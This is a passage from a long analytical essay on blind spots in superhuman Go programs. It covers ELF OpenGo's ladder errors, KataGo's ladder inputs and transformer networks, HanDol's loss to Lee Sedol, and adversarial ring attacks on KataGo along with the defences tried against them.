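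Raising the number of playouts from 1,600 to 6,400 generally reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them, even though Tian and colleagues found that doubling the playouts made the program roughly 200 Elo points stronger. They didn't run the test at 80,000 playouts, the setting for most of the professional games, so it doesn't show how many mistakes would have remained at that setting.

Tian and colleagues concluded that the network learned ladders slowly and "never fully mastered" them. More training helped, as David Silver's account of AlphaGo's delusions would predict, but 20 million games weren't enough. AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games when it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's ladders as an example of flaws that remain in superhuman programs.

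The team deliberately picked games in which a ladder mattered and describes the collection as a set of difficult cases, so the mistake rate on these positions isn't the rate in ordinary play. All of the positions came from the prototype's games, so they may over-represent the ladders that this network tended to get into. The team didn't test people or other programs on them. The study does establish that the weakness persisted through training and under a larger search, which scattered game records could not have shown.

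### Why the professionals still lost

Tian and colleagues published the prototype's estimates for eight of the professional games, two from each player. They take sudden drops in these estimates as signs of "various weaknesses" and give ladders as their example. They don't match each drop to a position, so it isn't clear how many involved ladders.

A sudden drop in the estimate can mean that the program has just made a mistake, or that it had been overrating its position and the search has only now reached the moves that show this. A ladder can cause both. If the program starts running from a ladder that works, the capture may at first be too many moves ahead for the search to find. Each exchange brings the capture closer, until the search reaches it and the estimate falls. By then the program has added more stones to the group it is about to lose.

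In the fourth released game, ELF OpenGo tried to escape from a ladder in which it was already caught, and the professional captured two stones. Uberdude considered whether the program had sacrificed the stones to make a later ladder breaker more effective. He rejected this explanation because the sacrifice gave up too much and the program's estimate swung widely, which suggested that it had misjudged the position. The program used about 80,000 playouts a move in this game, so weak hardware does not explain the error.

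After the capture, ELF OpenGo rated itself as behind, but the professional soon fell behind again. A ladder error loses the game only if the opponent's later mistakes are too small to offset it, and even top professionals made large ones. In *Analysis of Pro vs Elf with LeelaElf*, Uberdude reviewed another of the games with ELF OpenGo's network running inside Leela Zero's search. He listed six major mistakes that had brought the professional's winning chances down to 20%. Because the review used ELF OpenGo's own network, it would have missed any error that both players shared. In the same game, he found that the network had overlooked a way to kill a group in the top left, a blind spot unrelated to ladders.

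Tian gives another reason in his slides. He answers "No" to the question "Did we solve ladder?" and explains that the program stays strong because it plays other moves to avoid these situations. Training could produce this habit without teaching the network to read ladders. If it often loses after entering them, it learns to give lower priors to the moves that lead there. In many positions another move is nearly as good, so avoiding the ladder weakens its play only slightly.

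The slides don't show how often the program avoided ladders, but avoidance would fit its record. The same may be true of AlphaGo Zero, which probably either read most ladders or avoided them when it beat the Lee version. ELF OpenGo had as many blocks as the version of Zero that won that match, and it beat nearly everyone without reading ladders reliably. This makes avoidance more plausible for Zero too, though the two programs differed in settings that DeepMind hadn't published.

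Avoiding ladders protects a program less well against an opponent who tries to force one. Tian and colleagues don't say whether the professionals knew about the weakness. Like Master's opponents, the players had few games in which to look for it and good reason to play normal moves.

### Whether retraining removed the error

Facebook released the prototype as v0, the prototype after about 250,000 more training steps as v1, and the final network as v2. Uberdude, posting in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, compared v1 and v2 on the ladder from the fourth professional game, again using Leela Zero's search.

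v1 still wanted to run from the ladder. After a few thousand playouts, v2 did not, although running briefly became its top choice during the search. Uberdude thought it might still make the mistake if it stopped at around 1,600 playouts. So the extra training hadn't fixed the prototype's error in this position, while a fresh start mostly had. One ladder can't show whether starting again was what mattered, because v2 also had more filters per layer.

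In the same thread, another user asked whether ELF OpenGo could now read ladders correctly, after seeing v2 make questionable ladder moves in a couple of games against Leela Zero's network 204. dfan correctly thought that the team had deliberately left out a ladder-reader. Uberdude reported that an ELF developer had confirmed the ladder problem, and that the team had avoided special fixes to stay true to DeepMind's approach.

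### Memorised ladders

Tian's slides sketch how self-play might teach a network about ladders. At first the program tries to escape a ladder all the way to the end and loses. Later it recognises the loss a little earlier and stops running sooner, and eventually it doesn't run at all. At each stage the network learns to judge positions slightly further from the capture, so it has to learn the ladder backwards, from the capture to the first move.

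Most of what the network learned didn't seem to spread back through the game this slowly. Tian and colleagues had expected it to learn the endgame well before the middle game, because the network learns from the result of a game and learns about the last moves first. Instead, its choices for moves 61–120 and 121–180 came to match the prototype's at almost the same rate. They suggest that the network quickly gets easy positions right because its design suits them, and then learns the hard ones.

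ELF OpenGo's developers suspect that ladders are hard because a convolutional network lacks the right inductive bias (its design doesn't make the relevant rule easy to learn), so it memorises particular ladders instead. According to Facebook's blog post, each extra length of ladder probably needs extra training.

The structure of these networks makes this plausible. A person learns one step of the chase and repeats it until the group reaches the edge or another stone. A convolutional layer applies the same calculation everywhere on the board, which helps the network recognise a shape wherever it appears, but each layer has its own learned weights. If the network follows the diagonal one step per layer, it has to learn that step separately in each layer, and training on short ladders may not teach the step to the later layers. Twenty blocks can carry information across the whole board, so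 the reach of the layers wasn't the obstacle.

Tian and colleagues didn't test this conjecture. A good test would train a network on ladders up to a certain length and then try it on longer ones. More simply, they could have used their own positions to check whether the network got a ladder right in one orientation and wrong in another, which would mean it probably hadn't learned a general rule. But they report only overall mistake rates. Memorising may be avoidable, since xela later tested Leela Zero and found a 40-block network whose priors did change with the ladder.

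### Long lines and a search that samples

Facebook gave a second explanation in its blog post. Even if the search is likely to choose each correct move in a long ladder, it is unlikely to choose all of them. With a 95% chance of getting each move right, the chance of getting 30 in a row is 0.95 to the power 30, or about 21%. The same arithmetic would have made long ladders slow for AlphaGo Zero to learn.

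That is still plenty for a search of this size. The table shows roughly how many playouts would follow a 30-move ladder to its end if each playout picked its moves independently with the given probability. The numbers are slightly too high because the earliest playouts can't get that far.

| Chance of the right move at each step | Chance of 30 in a row | Of 1,600 playouts | Of 6,400 playouts | Of 80,000 playouts |
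|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 343 | 1,374 | 17,171 |
| 90% | 4.2% | 68 | 271 | 3,391 |
| 80% | 0.12% | 2 | 8 | 99 |
| 70% | 0.002% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

So the argument works only if some of the probabilities are well below 95%, though a single low one can be enough. Leela Zero's network 116 gave running from the broken ladder a prior of 6%. If one of the 30 moves has that probability and the other 29 have 95%, only about 22 of 1,600 playouts reach the end.

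The moves chosen in each playout also depend on the results of earlier ones. A bad result for the side that leaves the ladder sends later playouts back to the forced line, so the search can follow a ladder much more often than its priors suggest. The value network can also help by recognising the result before the search reaches the capture. xela's *How LZ reads out ladders* makes this point with the example of a network that detects the loss after ten moves. With an 80% chance of following the ladder at each step, about 170 of 1,600 playouts would get that far, compared with 2 for the full 30 moves.

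Both of these corrections depend on the value network. If it misjudges the positions halfway through the chase, moves that leave the ladder may not get low values, and nothing then steers the search back to it. The two conjectures therefore overlap, because a network that has memorised only some ladders will give poor priors and poor evaluations on the others, making it harder for the search to reach the end.

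The improvement from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts doesn't show whether the search or the networks caused the ladder errors, because a larger search should help in either case. Testing the networks with no search would be more informative. If a network's first choice was usually right and the full program still made mistakes, the search would be at fault. If the first choice was often wrong, and wrong more often on longer ladders, the problem would mainly be what the network had learned. Facebook (2018) published just over 100 ladder scenarios with the program's code, and the saved networks were also available, so anyone with a suitable graphics chip could have run that test.

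## Repairing ladders: KataGo's inputs and later network designs

Unlike Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, David Wu's KataGo works out each ladder with a small exact search and gives the result to its neural network as an input. Other researchers have since tried changing the network so that it can judge ladders without this help.

### Which ladder facts KataGo supplies

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists 18 grids that the network receives for each position. Four of them concern ladders:

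- One marks the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position.
- Two mark the stones that a ladder could capture one turn and two turns earlier.
- One marks the points where a move would catch an opposing group in a ladder.

In *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu, posting as lightvector, explained that the two older grids help the network recognise moves that make or break a ladder. If a stone is marked in the previous turn's grid but not in the current one, the last move broke the ladder.

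The search that fills the grids can be small because a ladder leaves both sides so few choices. It can work like this:

1. Take a group with one or two liberties. If it has two, go to step 4.
2. With one liberty left, the fleeing side either extends the group or captures one of the chasing stones.
3. Count the group's liberties again. With three or more it has escaped, and with only one the attacker captures it.
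4. With two liberties, the attacker tries an atari on each of them in turn, and the search goes back to step 2 after each. The ladder works if either atari leads to a capture.

KataGo gives its network the ladder status of every position it evaluates, including those reached during search. The network therefore has the result before the search uses any playouts to read the ladder. Leela Zero has to read the same ladder again in every variation where it matters, which can take thousands of playouts each time.

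The network also receives liberty counts, but these do little for ladders, where the hard part is predicting how a long chase ends. In *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita, 2021), a thread on the computer-go mailing list, Wu wrote that a trained network recognises atari very easily.

Wu claimed that KataGo should never be wrong about a direct ladder, one that a player can start or continue at once. It might still play a step or two of a broken ladder when losing badly. The network has to learn from self-play how to use the marks.

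### How much the inputs help

Wu trained one version of KataGo without any Go-specific inputs and compared it with the full version. After about two days' worth of self-play, the full version was rated 1,329 Elo and the other 1,168, so the full version should win about 72% of their games. The version without the inputs needed about 1.55 times as much training as the full version to reach 1,168.

Wu concluded that such inputs still speed up learning, even though AlphaZero succeeded without them. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder grids, because Wu also removed the liberty counts, the grids that mark unconditionally safe areas, and two small rules about passing that shorten the end of the game. He measured playing strength, not ladder mistakes, so ladders could account for many of the 161 points or fairly few.

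A forum comparison gives more direct evidence. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, ez4u tested KataGo 1.3.3, with a 15-block network, on a position where Leela Zero's network 266 still answered a ladder breaker wrongly after 1.3 million playouts. KataGo answered correctly in 252 playouts, only 3 of which went to Q14, Leela Zero's choice.

A simple explanation is that when Black broke the ladder, the mark on the threatened stone disappeared from one turn's grid to the next, and the network could respond to that change without reading the chase. One position is a weak test, and the two programs differed in other ways. Still, KataGo got the position right with a much smaller network and about 5,000 times fewer playouts, so the ladder inputs probably made most of the difference.

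Another user, named And, tried KataGo on the start of a ladder from a game that ELF OpenGo's final network had lost. KataGo immediately chose a different move.

### What the inputs leave out

The grids cover only stones that are already on the board. Suppose a ladder would begin after 6 more moves and then last for 40. The grids don't show it in the current position, but they give its result once the search has played those 6 moves. KataGo therefore has to search only 6 moves ahead, while Leela Zero may have to search 46. But the grids don't help if the search abandons the line before the ladder starts.

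*KataGo Ladder Blindness*, posted by sunshower in December 2021, showed a game against Leela Zero in which KataGo favored a move that relied on a ladder several moves later, but the ladder didn't work. Its highest-rated 40-block network still suggested the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts. The final network from KataGo's previous training run handled the position correctly, so further training may have introduced the error. Wu replied that the program was misreading a deep ladder-breaking tactic, which he called "not exactly a blind spot". His distinction is reasonable if the program misread only this tactic, but one example can't show whether it misread similar ones.

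The grids also mark each ladder separately. White may have two working ladders that Black can break with a single move, after which White can repair only one. Until Black plays that move, the grids mark both ladders as working, and KataGo depends on its network or its search to find the move. The grids also don't cover loose ladders, chases in which the attacker sometimes leaves the group with two liberties, because Wu defines a ladder as a series of ataris.

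Wu acknowledged in Yamashita's thread that ladder inputs have "some bad side effects". Chasing a group in a broken ladder is occasionally right, because the stones gained on the way can kill another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol played a well-known game of this kind. When the input shows that the ladder fails, KataGo searches the chase less and so becomes worse at finding these exceptions. Wu accepted this because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times as common.

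The ladder from Uberdude's game, which White could rescue by cutting at G2, may be another such exception. xela wrote that even a recent KataGo couldn't easily find what the position offered.

KataGo also had trouble with Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner sequence named after a Chinese professional. It combines ladders with capturing races, in which each side tries to capture the other's group first. Wu counted at least five or six enormous blind spots among its variations. Although version 1.3.5 had the ladder inputs, it was still likely to be losing by the end of the sequence because it had rarely played the sequence in training. Wu mostly fixed this by starting some self-play games from positions people supplied. By early 2021, KataGo often won games from the flying dagger.

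### A cheap repair for a known gap

There is a good case for Wu's approach, because the ladder search adds no strategic advice and only works out what follows from the rules in a narrow kind of position. KataGo still began with random play and used no human games. It overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, while ELF OpenGo had trained for about two weeks on 2,000. The ladder inputs explain only part of that saving, but making the network rediscover ladders wastes computing power if the goal is a strong program.

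Darren Cook, a participant in the thread, agreed that the results of tactical searches should make a program stronger, all else being equal. But he worried that the searches would slow it down, because code with many branches is hard to run in parallel. KataGo's results suggest that the slowdown is acceptable for ladders, though they don't measure it separately.

The larger objection is that someone has to find the gap first. Players had known about ladders for centuries, and programmers had an exact way to solve them. But nobody had a list of positions like the fight that AlphaGo misjudged in Game 4, and no short routine could have worked out who was winning. Wu's repair for the flying dagger is more flexible because it needs only example positions, but people still had to notice the failures and supply the examples. After sunshower reported the misread ladder, Wu said he would see whether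 it could be useful for training.

Ladder inputs work extremely well for ladders, but they are a poor model for dealing with blind spots in general because adding them doesn't show a developer which other positions the program misjudges.

### Ladders and ratings

Ladder errors also made programs' ratings less reliable. Hiroshi Yamashita maintains CGOS, the server whose games supplied ELF OpenGo's ladder test. In January 2021, Rémi Coulom reconnected an old version of his Go program, Crazy Stone, to the server. It used the same network and hardware as three years before, but its rating was about 450 points lower.

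Coulom first suspected that the rating had drifted because many older programs had left the server. A few days later he noticed that a small version of Crazy Stone, limited to 15 playouts a move, had beaten Leela Zero's network 286 twice. Very similar ladders in the opening had decided both games. He thought such a large blind spot in a strong program was likely to make the gap between strong and weak programs look smaller in the ratings than it was.

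Suppose program A is rated 400 points above program C, so the Elo model expects A to score about 91% against it. If A misreads a ladder in a fifth of their games and loses all of those, but plays at its usual level in the rest, its score falls to about 73%, which corresponds to a gap of only 170 points. Against an opponent that misreads the same ladders, the weakness might not lower A's score at all. A's rating therefore depends on which opponents happen to be connected.

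The server's ratings can't represent this, because they describe each program with a single number. As another participant, Dan Schmidt, pointed out, they can't predict a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Wu agreed that ladders were one of the most noticeable causes of such inconsistencies and doubted that randomising the openings would remove them. But he thought a wider range of long-running opponents would improve the ratings more than fixing ladders or openings. Nobody in the thread worked out how much of Crazy Stone's 450-point drop came from ladders.

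Cook assumed that AlphaZero-style networks read ladders successfully, because otherwise people would hear about them losing lots of games to ladder mistakes. Wu replied that all the reproductions without ladder inputs, including MiniGo and SAI, seemed to have at least some trouble with ladders. With a few tens of thousands of playouts, the search usually solves a ladder at or near the current position in time. Mistakes deeper in the tree still make the evaluations worse, which Wu guessed might weaken a program by 20 to 50 Elo points. If he was right, a program without the problem would win 53% to 57% of its games against an otherwise identical one, an advantage that is easy to overlook.

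The problem becomes obvious when the search is small. Programs on CGOS often run at 200 or 800 playouts a move. Wu wrote that at that level they still play like top professionals or better in almost everything except ladders. He attached a game in which Leela Zero's network 285, with 2,000 playouts a move, tried to break a ladder and failed, then played the ladder out anyway and immediately lost.

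### Changing the network

ELF OpenGo's developers had suspected that convolutional networks were badly suited to ladders. Wu partly agreed, but his visualisation of KataGo's network suggested that such networks can learn something useful about them. It showed the network tracing a diagonal band six points wide across the board from a ladder. He thought the training method was a large part of the problem, because a network that doesn't yet understand ladders learns them poorly from search.

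KataGo's first networks already used global pooling to share information across the board. It computes averages and maximums over all the points and feeds them back to every point. This made training about 1.6 times as efficient, but it's unlikely to help much with ladders. An average can show that White is strong overall, but a ladder may depend on whether one white stone is at Q16 or Q15.

Transformer layers, which are common in language models, keep more of that detail. For each point on the board, they use attention to weight every other point and combine information from those points according to the weights. A single layer can therefore directly connect the corner where a ladder starts to the stone that breaks it.

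A team at Academia Sinica in Taiwan tested this idea. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ResTNet, a design that alternates ordinary residual blocks with transformer blocks. (This Wu isn't KataGo's author.) The team compared two 10-block networks on the full board, one with only residual blocks and one with three of them replaced by transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server, with no self-play.

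To find out what the networks had learned about ladders, the team collected 1,655,000 ladder patterns (1,665,000 according to an appendix) from Tygem games. The fleeing group escaped in half of them and died in the rest. The team then froze each network and trained a small additional output, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal state whether the group would escape. They tested the probes on a separate set of 166,500 patterns.

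| Network | Blocks | Probe accuracy on ladders | Win rate against four small KataGo networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual only | 10 residual | 59.15% | 53.6% |
| ResTNet | 7 residual, 3 transformer | 80.01% | 60.9% |

The improvement is large, and the test set is big enough to rule out chance. The improvement seems to depend on how easily the network can learn to combine information from distant stones, which supports the ELF team's suspicion. The reach of the convolutions doesn't explain it, because ten blocks are enough to span the board.

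The residual network may have held more information about ladders than its 59% suggests. That score looks close to guessing, but the team counted any output between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. On the probe's scale, 1 meant an escape and −1 a capture, so an output of 0.4 for a group that escaped counted as an error even though it had the correct sign. Ju and colleagues don't separate these uncertain outputs from confident mistakes.

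### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that a small additional output can extract information about the ladder from the network's internal state, but not that the network uses this information to choose moves. A network could represent the result of a ladder quite well and still give the running move a tiny prior. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* addresses this gap for Leela Zero by looking for the components that cause its ladder judgements, and xela's test of seven networks addressed it by comparing the priors for a working ladder and a broken one.

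The probe also examines the network without search. With search, a program might correct many of the 20% that ResTNet's probe got wrong, or it might fail on ladders that the probe got right because its search never reached them. Ju and colleagues didn't have the programs play out the ladder positions, so the probe accuracies don't show how often the programs misread ladders in games. The better win rate doesn't show this either, since the transformer blocks may have helped with many other things.

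The training data also limits the result. Strong players seldom start ladders that fail or run from ladders that work, so their games contain few examples of what happens when someone does. Wu had already found that a network trained to predict professional moves didn't learn long ladders. Either design might learn more from self-play than it did from human games, but the team didn't train full-board Go networks that way because of the cost.

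Transformer layers aren't better in every arrangement, either. On a 9-by-9 board, where the team did use self-play, a network made only of transformer blocks won about 40% of its games against KataGo networks, compared with about 55% for one made only of residual blocks and about 61% for the best mixture. Attention also doesn't remove every weakness that spans the board. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built on a vision transformer remained vulnerable to an attack unrelated to ladders.

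### Ladder reading in 2026

KataGo itself adopted transformers in 2026. On 15 September, KataGo's training site announced that training with the new models appeared fast and healthy. AI Sensei, which sells KataGo analysis, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the strongest of them gives significantly better analysis with the same number of playouts and misreads fewer complicated fights. Neither announcement reports a test on ladders.

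There seems to be no published ladder test of KataGo's current networks, so it isn't clear how many errors remain. The 80% from ResTNet can't be applied to them, because that network was much smaller and learned from human games. Direct ladders have probably not been a serious problem for KataGo since 2019. Ladders that begin several moves ahead, or depend on another tactic along the way, still caused occasional mistakes at the end of 2021, and it is unclear whether the transformer networks fixed them. The published networks of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo haven't changed, so they still misread simple ladders when run with a small search.

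## Later failures compared with the early ones, 2019 to 2026

In December 2019, a misread ladder helped Lee Sedol win one more game against a program, this time HanDol, from the South Korean company NHN. The game was part of a three-game farewell match. Lee had announced his retirement the month before, because being the best human player meant little to him while programs were better. The match was mixed evidence for the view, by then easy to hold, that AlphaGo's and Leela Zero's failures were problems of early development. Attacks that researchers later built against KataGo were a much harder test of that view.

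### Lee's farewell match

HanDol was strong, though weaker than Jueyi, the best Chinese program. Asia Economy's *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'* lists five leading Korean professionals HanDol had beaten the previous winter, ending with Shin Jin-seo, the country's top-ranked player. Shin said that AI "basically makes no mistakes", Aju News reported.

Lee began the first game with two handicap stones. Yeo Dong-eun (2019), in the Korean outlet MyDaily, reports that Lee also gave HanDol the usual 7.5-point bonus for White. Yeo had explained when the match was announced that programs applied this bonus by default whenever they played White. In an even game Black has one stone on the board before White's first move, so Lee's advantage was one extra move. He said he had won fewer than half of his practice games with two stones.

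The result of each game set the handicap for the next. The scores come from the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020).

| Game | Lee's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 18 December | Two stones, 7.5 points to HanDol | Lee won in 92 moves |
| 2, 19 December | None | HanDol won |
| 3, 21 December | Two stones, 7.5 points to HanDol | HanDol won in 181 moves |

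In the first game, Lee took three corners and played more defensively than usual. HanDol estimated its chance of winning at around 10% early on, then surrounded a black group on the right side, and its estimate rose to about 30%. At move 78, Lee counterattacked against three of the surrounding white stones. HanDol miscalculated a ladder, and Lee caught the three stones in a net, which blocks every escape from a distance instead of giving atari at each step. The capture saved his group. HanDol's estimate was below 4% soon after move 87, and it resigned about two hours earlier than the organisers had expected the game to end.

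In the forum thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), Uberdude suggested that a ladder might have confused HanDol. The program could have broken the net by capturing some of the black stones that formed it, but the ladder it needed for this didn't work.

Commentators quoted in *Lee Se-dol beats Korean-made AI in 1st round* (Kim, 2019) called Lee's move 78 against HanDol critical, and the number reminded people of Game 4 against AlphaGo. HanDol's development lead said the program hadn't expected the move at all and that the coincidence gave him goosebumps. Lee said any professional would have played it, whereas nobody could have foreseen his 78th move against AlphaGo.

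Both moves were move 78, but they have little else in common. The wedge in 2016 would probably have failed against the right reply, while the net in 2019 captured the stones. Lee also didn't turn a lost game around in 2019, since HanDol's own estimate still made him the favourite. The shared number isn't very surprising. If the decisive move was equally likely to be any of Lee's 40 moves between 41 and 120, it had a 1 in 40 chance of being move 78.

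### What HanDol's mistake can and can't tell us

Too little search doesn't seem to explain the mistake. Later in *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, Uberdude relayed a video commentator's report that HanDol had spent 2 million playouts on move 78. In his own test, Leela Zero found the net after a few thousand. Lee suspected that HanDol had run on weaker hardware than he had expected, but even a modest machine can manage a few thousand playouts. If both figures are right, HanDol had a fault that a similarly trained program didn't share. Tryss found that KataGo wasn't perfect here either, as it overlooked Lee's follow-up at move 82.

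The handicap may have contributed. NHN had said that HanDol trained only on even games, but according to a television report, it trained on handicap games for two months after three years of even games. Either way, it had little experience of starting a game behind. Yoo Chang-hyuk, a professional who commentated on the game, thought HanDol was accurate in even games but unsteady with a handicap. Inexperience with handicaps explains some poor judgment in the opening better than it explains the net, because a ladder works the same way whoever is ahead.

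HanDol also misjudged a fight in the third game. It evaluated Lee's stones in the first corner as dying, until Lee found a clever way to save them. HanDol still drew level by about move 100 and won. Lee said afterwards that HanDol wasn't particularly strong in handicap games, and that some younger professionals would have beaten it.

As with AlphaGo in 2016, nobody outside the company could set up similar positions to see whether the program would repeat its mistakes.

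### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo's code and networks were public, so outsiders could run it as often as they liked. Starting in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used this access to develop an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat KataGo. They published the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

Their most successful attacker, the cyclic adversary, gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones. According to Ju and colleagues, the adversary surrounds the ring as KataGo builds it, then captures it. Most Go programs misjudge whether such a ring is alive, so KataGo doesn't defend it until it is too late and loses the whole group, which can stretch across much of the board.

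*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that the attackers won over 99% of their games when KataGo played without search, and over 97% when it used some search. At those rates, the attackers could produce the error almost whenever they wanted, rather than benefiting from an occasional unlucky game.

Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, showed that a person could do it too. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023, with what Asia Economy's *Human Imagination* calls "absurd moves". Even with a 10% chance of winning each game by normal play, which is generous for an amateur, he would have done this well less than once in a trillion attempts. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, whose headline reverses the result, describes Pelrine's result as the first human win over a Go program since 2016, which leaves out Lee's handicap win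 against HanDol.

Pelrine's games are important because they show that a person, not just a computer, could play the moves precisely enough to win. The method was simple enough to learn, and it worked against a program that no professional could expect to beat in a normal even game.

### Attempts to defend the programs

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences. They trained a program on hand-constructed positions, trained another against a succession of new attackers, and replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the attacks they were designed for, but all three failed against new attackers trained to beat them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

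The defenses did worse than the history of ladders would suggest. KataGo solves direct ladders with a simple routine, but nobody has a similar routine for working out whether a ring is alive. The defenders therefore had to rely on examples, and the new attackers found rings that the examples didn't cover.

Ju and colleagues had more success with ResTNet, the mixed residual and transformer network that also did better on ladders. They took 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo and restarted each from a position that already contained a ring. They played 30 games from each position, 720 in all. The purely residual network lost 70.44% of them, and ResTNet lost 23.91%.

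Another test measured how well the networks predicted who would own the ringed stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the residual network and 1.07 for ResTNet. A network that always output 0, the value for complete uncertainty, would have an error of 1. So the residual network often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence, and ResTNet, though much better, still made some large errors.

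The drop in losses is impressive because both networks learned from the same human games and differed only in design. But the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to ResTNet. Tseng's defended programs also did well against old attackers before losing to new ones. Until someone trains an attacker against ResTNet, 23.91% can't be treated as its real failure rate. KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 makes such a test more interesting.

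### Programs against exact solutions

An attack reveals positions where a program fails badly. Another way to look for errors is to test the program on positions that someone has already solved.

Husna and Müller used endgame puzzles from the book *Mathematical Go*. Nearly all the territory in these puzzles is settled, leaving only a few small areas undecided. Because these areas don't affect one another, an exact solver can analyse each one separately and work out the best order of play. In the starting puzzles, White wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake by White loses the game.

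The team tested a weak KataGo network with 6 blocks and a strong one with 18. The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo chose a correct move.

| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 playouts | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Same puzzles, areas separated | 22 | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
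| Later positions from perfect play | 126 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Simplified versions of one large puzzle | 371 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The last two rows look much better partly because those positions are easier. Many have 4 to 10 winning moves, while the original puzzles have only one or two.

KataGo then played games against the solver, using the strong network and 500 playouts a move. It kept 90.8% of its wins in the games from the third row. Small error rates add up over a game, so if KataGo gets each move right 98.3% of the time, it gets six in a row right about 90% of the time.

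More search didn't reliably help. As playouts increased from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 playouts and later switched to a losing one. In another, only K1 won, but almost all of the playouts after the first 25,600 went to F11. KataGo's evaluations were too similar to distinguish winning moves from losing ones, so extra playouts only added to the count of whichever move it rated slightly higher.

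These mistakes are less serious than losing a ring of stones. Husna and Müller chose puzzles in which half a point decides the game, and they didn't test professionals on them. In an ordinary game KataGo usually leads by enough to survive a one-point error, so to benefit from one, an opponent would first have to reach an endgame this close against a much stronger player.

The life-and-death problems in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* more closely resemble the early failures. Shih and colleagues used a solver that proves whether a group can live, and examined seven solved problems in detail. One depends on a rare tactic called *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then captures back in the space they leave. In one position from this problem, the solver's network gave White a value of 0.99 on a scale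 from −1 to 1, although Black was winning.

The search eventually corrected this, solving the problem after 522,342 positions, or 46,557 when it could reuse results from similar local patterns. In another problem the network again gave the losing side a value of 0.99, and the search brought it down to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on too few examples of *ishinoshita*, though they didn't test this by adding more.

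The network had only 5 blocks and was trained specifically to solve such problems, so its mistake is weak evidence about KataGo's error rate. But an exact proof shows that the network's confident evaluation was wrong, and nobody could provide such a proof for AlphaGo's 70% estimate in Game 4.

### The failures side by side

| | Move 78 (2016) | Ladders (from 2017) | HanDol's net (2019) | Rings in KataGo (from 2022) |
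|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the failure? | Lee Sedol, during a game | Users and developers | Lee Sedol, during a game | An attacker trained to find it |
| Could people repeat it at will? | Nobody outside DeepMind could test it | Yes, in chosen positions | No public test | Yes, in almost every game |
| Did more search help? | Unknown | Usually, but sometimes not even with 1.3 million playouts | Apparently not enough | Only slightly at the tested settings |
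| Did training or special inputs remove it? | More training fixed that position, according to DeepMind | Inputs mostly did, and training helped | Unknown | Training stopped known attacks but not new ones |
| Did it win games? | One | Some, mainly between programs | One, with a handicap | Nearly all |

The ring attacks stand out in the second and last rows. Lee's two wins each came from a failure he encountered once. Users could reproduce a ladder error by setting up the position, but in a game they first had to get the program to enter the ladder, and it might avoid the ladder or recover afterwards. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, could steer KataGo into forming a ring, and KataGo could not recover from losing it.

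### The case for growing pains

On this view, each early failure was a specific gap that closed as programs improved. DeepMind said it had fixed the position from Game 4, and the next version of AlphaGo won 60 games in a row. Wu gave KataGo ladder inputs, and direct ladders largely stopped being a problem. HanDol had also improved in this way. Song Tae-gon, a professional who had both beaten and lost to version 1.0, remembered bugs and a weak endgame, but version 2.0 beat Korea's leading players.

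David Silver supports this view most clearly, since he expected more training to correct AlphaGo's delusions. Wu's work on KataGo also fits it, because he fixed ladders and the flying dagger as separate problems, though he doesn't claim that every gap will close by itself. Ju and colleagues offer another version, in which they attribute the errors with both ladders and rings to the network's design, specifically the local view of its convolutional layers. Their new design improved play on both.

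Even the failed defences partly support this view. If most of the successful new attacks used rings, KataGo may have had one persistent weakness rather than many unrelated ones. A better network could fix it, as a better input fixed the weakness with ladders.

KataGo was far stronger than the AlphaGo that lost to Lee, and it had the ladder repair, yet it lost almost every game to a simple attack. If greater playing strength had been closing the gaps in general, an amateur shouldn't have been able to win 14 games out of 15. The list of repaired gaps is also misleading as evidence that few remain, because it includes only the gaps that someone found and would look just as good if there were many others.

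### The case for a lasting weakness

The opposing view starts from the premise that self-play teaches a program little about positions its own games rarely reach. Suppose a certain kind of ring matters in one self-play game in 100,000. A program that plays 20 million games would encounter it in 200 and gain almost nothing in average strength by judging it correctly, but an opponent who knows about the ring can aim for it in every game.

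Wang's and Tseng's teams make this case most directly, by showing that KataGo's very high average strength gave it little protection against an opponent that searched for its errors. Bill Spight's explanation of Leela Zero's ladder errors, that both sides in self-play share the same blind spots, also supports it, as does Silver's remark about holes in AlphaGo's knowledge. HanDol's trouble with handicap games is another plausible example, since it had trained almost entirely on even games.

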